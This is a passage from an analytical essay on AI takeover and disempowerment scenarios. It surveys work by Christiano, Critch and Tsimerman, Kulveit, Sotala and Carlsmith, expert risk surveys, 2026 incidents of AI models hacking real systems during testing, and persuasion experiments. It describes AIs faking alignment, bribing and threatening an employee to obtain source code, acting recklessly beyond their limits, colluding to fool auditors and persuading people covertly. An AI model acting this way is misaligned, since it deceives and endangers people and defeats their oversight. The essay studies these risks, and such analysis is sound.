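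In the sudden story, some systems seek influence. Training tries out a huge variety of strategies and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because pleasing its trainers helps it gain influence. If the trainers then favour systems that seem honest and straightforward, the influence-seekers have a reason to seem that way. Christiano did not know how common they would be. He thought it plausible that they would appear by default, but also possible that training would settle on roughly the right goal before a system was sophisticated enough to fake having it.

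Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures, or generals might find one day that their orders have no effect. The systems would be exploiting people's trust, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that there would be many separate systems, perhaps with no agreement between them. Christiano added that if people are good at catching small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that scares them into acting.

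The researcher Carl Shulman objected, in the comments on Christiano's post, that its gentle wording hid the violence. A journalist had read it as a story in which people merely become irrelevant, but AIs that control all the armies could take everything by force. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the sudden story, and that a takeover might follow within about a year of things going wrong. He thought that in the slow story even badly designed systems could avoid killing people for a long time, because "do not kill anyone" is much easier to specify than what people want from the future. He also wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, which readers of his post could easily miss.

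Shulman doubted that the slow scenario would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AIs would immediately use them to build better ones and undo the manipulation, while people without them would soon lose everything. This is a strong objection if people can tell which AIs are trustworthy. But if they can only measure whether an AI seems to have fixed the problem, they face the same difficulty as with burglary reports, which can fall even when burglaries don't.

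### Who intends the killing?

Christiano's slow story ends in disempowerment, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers futures that end in omnicide. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is slightly broader than extinction, and sorts these futures by who intends the killing. An event that fits several categories goes in the first one that applies. If somebody means to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies as a result, the omnicide counts as intentional.

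| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story | Does an AI exploit people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over jobs, markets and elections, and people can no longer get food | No |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a bigger attack, until there is a world war | No, rivalry between states is enough |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease after vaccinating its staff | No, the companies use AI as a tool |
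| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack with AI in simulated worlds | No, people do the planning |
| AI | A social media AI gets hold of a more capable system, and together they seize power | Yes |

The story in which nobody intends the killing begins in 2026 with chatbots that answer business letters. From 2027 humanoid robots become common, and people make friends with them because they are patient and keep secrets. Many robots argue passionately that they are conscious, in part because people have trained or asked them to. Some countries grant them rights. Human politicians start promising to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the results are good. Soon AIs are running for office in a few places.

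From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give a small share of their wages to their creators and the rest to charity. Before long they do nearly all the work and most of the buying, and they outnumber human voters. Solar panels for machines then earn landowners more than crops do. In an ordinary famine, hungry people bid up the price of food until farmers grow more of it, but in this scenario hardly anyone has wages to bid with. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to force a change. Machines kill the violent protesters, and most of the others starve within a few years.

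This story requires people to make some surprising choices, since they must let robots own property and vote nearly everywhere. Voters could prevent the ending at any time before they lost their majority by passing a law that reserved enough farmland to feed everyone. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left out solutions, though they believe there are plenty. Their story is best read as showing that a famine can happen without anyone intending harm, not that voters would fail to see one coming.

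In the story about an AI that intends to kill, people are vulnerable for a different reason. They are so wary of AGI that a strong taboo forbids it to affect anyone who has not consented. Companies therefore keep it in special facilities, where human employees carry out its instructions. Hardly anyone worries about narrower systems, such as the AI that runs a social media feed. But that AI has learned from human behaviour and picked up something like a desire to survive. It obtains robots from a manufacturer as a publicity stunt, then sends one to an employee of an AGI company with a bag of cash and an implied threat. The employee copies the AGI's source code for the social media AI.

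After a war, the survivors live pleasantly under the two AIs, which secretly build an economy that can run without people. Then the AIs use the survivors and the rest of the living world as raw material. The bribe is exploitation, and so is the comfortable life afterwards, since its purpose is to prevent further conflict until people no longer matter.

### When institutions stop needing people

Critch and Tsimerman describe how a robot economy might starve people but say less about why governments and markets would allow it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues offer a general explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. This second source of influence is easy to overlook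 because nobody has seen a society without it.

A café sells a woman coffee because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to produce what everyone else wants. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might be different because it could also do the jobs people would move to.

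The early stages could be misleading. In one simplified model, wages rise while AI is taking over only some tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Expecting AI to take over work can also make it happen sooner. A student who thinks software will do the accounts by the time she graduates may study something else, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to buy the software.

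States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from its citizens' work and spending. If half of them go on strike, it loses 40% of its income and will probably have to negotiate. If AI companies pay 95% of the taxes and citizens pay the rest, the same strike costs it 2.5%. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which has sometimes ended a regime. Automated forces might not refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts.

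Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, and tend to be less answerable to them. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, because its democratic institutions were already strong. But it still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, staff its army and work on the oil rigs. A state run by AI might not need its citizens for any of this, so the comparison could understate the problem.

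The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have needed living people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AIs could spread a belief whether or not it was good for anyone. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is a piece of culture that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

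These changes could leave people comfortable but powerless, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People would still have plenty of money, perhaps from shares or government payments, but their part in decisions would shrink towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Such a process can count as a takeover even without a coup.

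Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem instead of solving it. If wages fell, for example, voters could make the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens whose taxes once funded the state would then depend on its payments, so the state would have economic power over them and less reason to listen to them. Meanwhile, the AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

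People could lose control this way even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, because owners have to keep delegating as long as their competitors do. The owners are rivals, like the fishing crews on their lake, but here nobody is exploiting the rivalry. Building an AI that shares its company's aims would not stop this. Chin therefore classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many systems at once. Because no single event causes it, Chin expects much of the protective work to happen after AI is already in use, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

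Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AIs make, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since the more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only one country adopted such rules, it could end up weaker than the others. The researchers concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

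### Would people go along with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that gradual scenarios describe how machines change society but leave out how society would react. In these scenarios each loss of influence only leads to another, but people in real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise.

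His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He expects AI to divide societies in a similar way, between people whose jobs and investments depend on it and people who have lost work or freedom to it. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. Some people would become attached to AI companions, while others would rebel against machines that seemed to be telling them what to do.

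Jedlička also doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere. The European Union has stronger worker protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. He finds *AI 2027* closer to reality in this respect, because it at least includes conflict between countries.

Jedlička's most original point is that people may react before the AI arrives. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval large enough to change how companies build it, or whether they do. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological one people expect. If enough people believe a prediction that AI will disempower humanity, their reaction might even prevent that outcome.

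Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis have some good answers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, but they claim these lose their force as institutions stop needing people. Examples from the nineteenth century cannot refute that claim, because factories and armies then depended on people. Even so, the Luddites failed to stop the machines. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

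Conflict could also speed up the transfer of power. A government that fears riots has a reason to automate its police, and one that fears a war has a reason to automate its army, which is how Agent-5 gets its weapons factories. Jedlička's two camps would give a scheming AI more divisions to exploit, and he notes that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee social upheavals and perhaps trigger them.

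Differences between countries are a harder problem for the gradual scenarios, because some countries may choose to keep people in charge. The usual reply is that a cautious country will fall behind. This is convincing about armies but less so about living standards, because a country can be poorer than its neighbours for generations and still govern itself. If a few large, well-defended countries kept people in charge of their police and courts, disempowerment would not be global, and other countries could copy them.

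Jedlička's critique therefore suggests that a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but the same ending could still follow a struggle. He allows that events could match the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. The timing of that unrest would matter a great deal. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use because the studios could not yet make films without them.

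## What has to be true, and how likely is it?

The scenarios rest on different assumptions, so a discovery that rules out one scenario may leave the others as likely as before. The table below compares eight of the scenarios. In the table, "persuasion" means changing the minds of people who would otherwise refuse, and "robots" includes automated weapons and factories.

| Scenario | Speed of progress | One AI or many | Hidden aims | Reliance on persuasion | Reliance on robots |
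|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's seed AI | Very fast | One | Yes | Moderate, since hacking might do instead | High once it acts openly |
| Sable | One sudden jump, then about three years | One, in many copies | Yes | High | High after the plague |
| Clymer's U3 | Fast, about two years | One, in many copies | Yes | High, to start the war | High, in its hidden bases |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Fast, about three years | Several, which make a deal | Yes | Moderate, since people already want to deploy it | Very high |
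| Christiano's slow failure | Gradual | Many | No | Low, and only to raise scores | Low |
| Christiano's sudden failure | Gradual, then a quick collapse | Many | Yes, in some | Low | High if armies are automated |
| Critch and Tsimerman's robot economy | Gradual | Many | No | Moderate, as robots openly ask for rights | Total |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual | Many | No | Low | Moderate, mainly police and soldiers |

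Persuasion matters most when an AI starts with nothing and has to recruit people in secret. Robots eventually matter in nearly all the stories, because an AI that can only send messages needs somebody else to do the physical work. Five of the eight stories involve hidden aims. If researchers learned to detect these reliably, Galvanic could stop Sable on its first night, but the robot economy would grow just as before.

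Faster research makes it somewhat more likely that a single AI will overpower all the others. If research ran a hundred times faster than today, a laboratory one year ahead would have the equivalent of a century's lead, which might be enough for its AI to win. If rivals also copied ideas a hundred times faster, keeping that one-year lead would be as hard as keeping a century's lead is now. But copying depends partly on people and factories, which would probably not speed up as much as the research.

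The gradual stories rely on strong competition to explain why people carry on after seeing things go wrong. If a factory's AI colluded with the auditors to report fake revenue, the owners would presumably add more checks. If misbehaviour is easy to correct, repairs like this could keep AI safe indefinitely. But if each repair only trains systems to get around the checks, more capable systems will have the same fault.

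In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues trace the broadest disagreement among experts to assumptions about how powerful AI will soon become and whether anyone can control it. Some experts expect AI to do much of people's work but leave states and markets in place. Others expect superintelligence within years, which could let the first country to build it dominate the rest, or could itself dominate everyone if its makers can't control it. Many heads of AI companies agree with the pessimists that people could not contain a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but they are more hopeful about solving that problem in time.

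### Routes that need less than total superiority

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, complained that most discussion followed a single plot, in which a laboratory builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that such a specific story has too many details that might be wrong. Sotala responded by listing alternatives at each step. He called the risk disjunctive, meaning that any one of several possibilities might be enough.

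An AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if it is good enough at one harmful thing. Sotala called these abilities crucial capabilities and discussed social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI that is bad at running a business might still be able to start an epidemic. How good it has to be depends on the defences it faces, so the same AI could be dangerous in a country with weak hospitals and much less dangerous in one that detects outbreaks early.

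An AI also does not need a decisive strategic advantage to cause a catastrophe. Sotala defined a major strategic advantage as an edge large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, one that kills ten million people or more. An AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

Bostrom's AI waits until it is sure to win, but an AI with rivals may not be able to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 5% today and would be 30% in a year, but there is a 90% chance that another AI will act first. Waiting then gives it only a 3% chance (0.30 × 0.10), so it does better by attacking now. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems make this calculation, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

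An AI also does not always have to escape. Its makers might release it to make money, because they trust it, or because they think confining it is wrong. Someone close to death might release one as a last hope. An AI could even stay confined and still be in charge, because few managers will risk their jobs by overruling an adviser that has never been wrong.

Sotala's list answers the complaint about burdensome details. It makes a catastrophe seem more likely, but not necessarily a takeover, since a failed attack would alert governments to the danger. But Sotala pointed out that a disaster could also weaken institutions and make it harder to cooperate against the next AI. There is no precedent to show which effect would be stronger.

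### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk by breaking the argument for it into six premises and judging how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

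| By 2070 | His estimate | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Progress could be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools might do the work as well |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing might remove most of the problem |
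| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Smaller failures come first, and people respond to them |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People might contain and correct it |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

Carlsmith used "existential catastrophe" loosely, to mean something that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

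The second premise could hold even if nobody wanted an AI that makes its own plans. Carlsmith compared the situation to a market where flammable tables are the cheapest to make, so manufacturers have an incentive to make them even though customers would prefer tables that don't burn.

The fifth premise covers a very wide range of outcomes. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the world recovers from disasters of that size. Carlsmith thought people might also recover from one caused by AI. People have held back from risky technologies before. Countries such as the United States built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. However, a world that had already let AI systems do that much damage would have missed or ignored several earlier warnings.

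Some of Carlsmith's figures now look too low. Companies already sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If the first two premises are certain and the other four stay the same, the overall probability roughly doubles, to 10%. His 40% for the third premise should probably rise as well, because he based it partly on fifty years being a long time to learn how to make AI safe.

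The result is very sensitive to such changes. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering each by ten gives about 2%. Carlsmith's own high and low guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

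One objection to this method is that it follows a single route to catastrophe. Suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). An estimate that covers only one route would therefore miss most of the danger.

The routes to an AI takeover are not independent, though. Suppose all four require a misaligned AI, which has a 20% chance of arising, and each route then has a 25% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14% (0.20 × (1 − 0.75⁴)), down from about 19% if they were independent, and no number of extra routes can raise it above 20%. When routes all depend on the same condition, listing more of them therefore adds less to the overall risk than it seems to.

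Carlsmith's premises are also much broader than a story like Sable's. The fifth leaves open how AIs disempower people, and he thought the possible methods mattered in roughly similar ways whether there was one AI or many. So the objection is weaker against him than against someone who multiplies the odds of each event in a specific story. He accepted that his figure was still a lower bound, because a system that doesn't meet one of his definitions could seek power anyway, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition doesn't cover AIs that put the wrong people in power or do permanent harm without seeking power, so his estimate mostly excludes the robot economy and gradual disempowerment.

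A second objection is that people are reluctant to call anything 95% likely, so every extra premise tends to pull the product down. They may also fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking about the argument as six premises. But he pointed out that using fewer premises can bias the estimate upward, by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

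### Do AIs act against their makers' wishes?

Studying current AI can reveal more about the third and fourth premises than about the others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits this part of the argument into separate claims: some AIs will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use, some capable AIs will have goals that conflict with people's, and some of those AIs will seek power to achieve their goals.

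In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during several companies' tests. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which exclude a separate one that British government testers reported. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

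These incidents show that AIs sometimes do serious things their makers do not want, but are much weaker evidence of secret ambitions. A demolition crew that is told a building is empty, hears voices inside and carries on is dangerously reckless, but it is not plotting against its employer. The Claude models were likewise trying to finish the work they had been given. Of the three claims in the 2023 review, the incidents support the second, at least in that the models put their task above limits their makers cared about. The incidents give little support to the third, and the models were a poor example of the first, since they misjudged whether they were in a test.

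This kind of failure fits Christiano's slow story, in which systems pursue a score too single-mindedly, better than it fits Bostrom's or Sable's. It could still contribute to a takeover, because an AI that is reckless about a task will also be reckless about whatever the task seems to require. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, needed no goal beyond playing chess to be dangerous.

Anthropic found no concealment in the four incidents, which is mildly reassuring. If AIs hid their actions in half of such incidents, the chance of finding no concealment in four would be only 6% (0.5⁴). But if they did so in 30% of incidents, the chance would be 24% (0.7⁴), so four cases cannot rule out that rate. They may not be a fair sample either, because Anthropic was examining its own models, and an AI that successfully hid a break-in would not be on the list.

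Carlsmith expected warnings like these. His main reason for doubting the fourth premise was that people would see many small failures before a trillion-dollar one and act on them. The damage in 2026 was far below a trillion dollars, and the companies disclosed it. Governments can also act quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that on June 12 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. It is harder to tell whether people will fix the underlying problem or only the faulty test set-ups, and Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises largely depend on which they do.

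### What experts have estimated

The best-known survey to ask directly about the overall odds took place in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The survey predates most of the progress described here.

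Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. Both are right, because the survey is decent evidence of what researchers worry about but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

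In an older survey, from August 2020, 75 researchers who specialised in AI safety and governance were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average they gave 16% to a single AI that quickly comes to dominate the world, 16% to many influence-seeking systems that fail together, and 18% to systems that pursue easily measured goals. They gave a combined 26% to war and deliberate misuse, and the rest to other causes.

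These percentages are shares of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. If that chance were 10%, a scenario with a 16% share would have a 1.6% chance of happening. Respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the typical respondent rated their own confidence at two on a scale from zero to six. Still, people who had spent years on the subject did not favour the single-AI scenario, which gets most of the attention.

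The newest large forecast comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median AI expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves between now and 2030:

| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
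|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid case it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters on both sides explained the difference by saying that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. Some doubted that any catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. Judging by events since the survey closed, the rapid case now looks more relevant.

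*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look far more alarming. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 saw one another's reasoning over three rounds and could revise their answers. They estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if companies and governments add no new precautions. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. A single very expensive cyberattack would count, so the 21.5% does not contradict the other panel's 1%.

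Estimates of takeover depend just as much on what the question asks. A forecast that counts only deaths would miss a gradual loss of control, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts separately from extinction. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They were answering the same question but had different outcomes in mind, since some did not consider humanity disempowered if AIs were in charge but human preferences still shaped the future.

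Individual estimates are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amadori and colleagues list Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at 0%.

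### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe, and are not calibrated against how often such things happen. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way they can check a 10% chance of rain, by seeing whether it rains on about ten of every hundred days with that forecast.

The people who answer are also rarely a neutral sample. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk go because they are already worried. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the average in the 2023 survey, although the question was worded slightly differently. Carlsmith said the people he talked to most about the subject, including friends and colleagues, were "heavily selected" for being concerned, and that he could not fully correct for this.

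Selection can work in the other direction too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or it may be that people who find the arguments unconvincing at first see no reason to study them.

Most national security professionals do not work on AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that over half of those surveyed put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they would accept. This suggests that the worry has spread beyond AI researchers, but it is weak evidence of the actual odds, because people differ in how much risk they accept. The full report, *AI and the Future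 of National Security* (2026), discloses that the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about AI, was a partner in the project.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question, and their answers came out at about 10%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent respondents would be, because the models all learned from human writing, much of it probably the same.

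Discussion does not seem to produce agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Months of structured discussion brought the two groups little closer.

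Part of this gap comes from people's starting estimates. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a 2024 review of the arguments that AIs with bad goals will control the future, judged several of them suggestive and none strongly compelling. It concluded that the answer depends heavily on how likely a person thinks it is, before hearing any argument, that some new thing will destroy the world. Someone who starts at one in a million needs overwhelming evidence to reach 10%, much more than someone who starts at one in a hundred.

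The rest of the gap is more open to evidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed about present facts. They differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Each year of progress tests the forecasts of speed, and contained failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, provide some evidence about recovery.

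## How well can AI manipulate people now?

Sable needed help from strangers to spread, and U3 had to convince governments that its evidence was real to start a war. Nobody can test how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but researchers have measured how far today's chatbots can shift people's opinions and how often those chatbots choose blackmail in a simulated office.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

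*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, most of them with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with the persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

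The human persuaders had plenty of help. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models still did better than every group of people, shifting opinions by about 13 points on average:

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
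|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the 275 debaters and members of the public, not one had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Forty-three of the debaters came back to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly at most, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

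This suggests that the AI won by making more claims rather than by having special insight into people. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied whether few or many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

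In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Participants gave away real money, but a person who gives an extra 21 pence after a chat might still refuse to hand over a password.

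Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An AI that needed the public's lasting loyalty would therefore have to keep talking to people, though the fading would not matter if it only needed someone to agree to something in a single meeting.

The participants were also volunteers paid to read long messages from a stranger. The experiments did not include face-to-face conversation, and an experienced negotiator or a trusted friend might have done better than the debaters.

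### Why training matters more than size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this ability in an earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and found that a model's size mattered less than its later training. They estimated that a model given ten times as much computing power in its initial training would shift opinions by about 1.6 points more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

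The researchers also tried to train for persuasion directly. They built a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. They had a small, freely available model write at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A fugitive AI like Sable might therefore not need much computing power to persuade people.

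Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, made AI less than half a point more persuasive on average. Of eight strategies, giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. But some models became less accurate when told to use it. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it any more persuasive.

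### What secrecy costs

In all these conversations the persuader argued openly, but a scheming AI would often want to hide that it was arguing for anything. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 American voters. They had already spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot that could search the web and help with everyday tasks.

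The researchers randomly divided the voters into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, each person in one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

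Eight weeks of secret arguments moved people by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift is small enough to be chance, though a more sensitive three-question measure did find a slight effect.

One obstacle was finding an excuse to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money, and partway through the study they added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

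The arguments that did get through were weak. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical secret conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. The researchers estimated that people who received at least one secret argument changed their views less than a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. The secrecy was also imperfect, since people with the secret persuader were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

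An AI that hides its arguments faces a trade-off, because an argument long enough to change someone's mind is easier to notice. It would be hard to shift a whole country's opinions this way without anyone finding out, especially as outsiders can regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and compare its answers. But the researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained, and nobody had trained it specifically to persuade, so a determined company or AI might do better.

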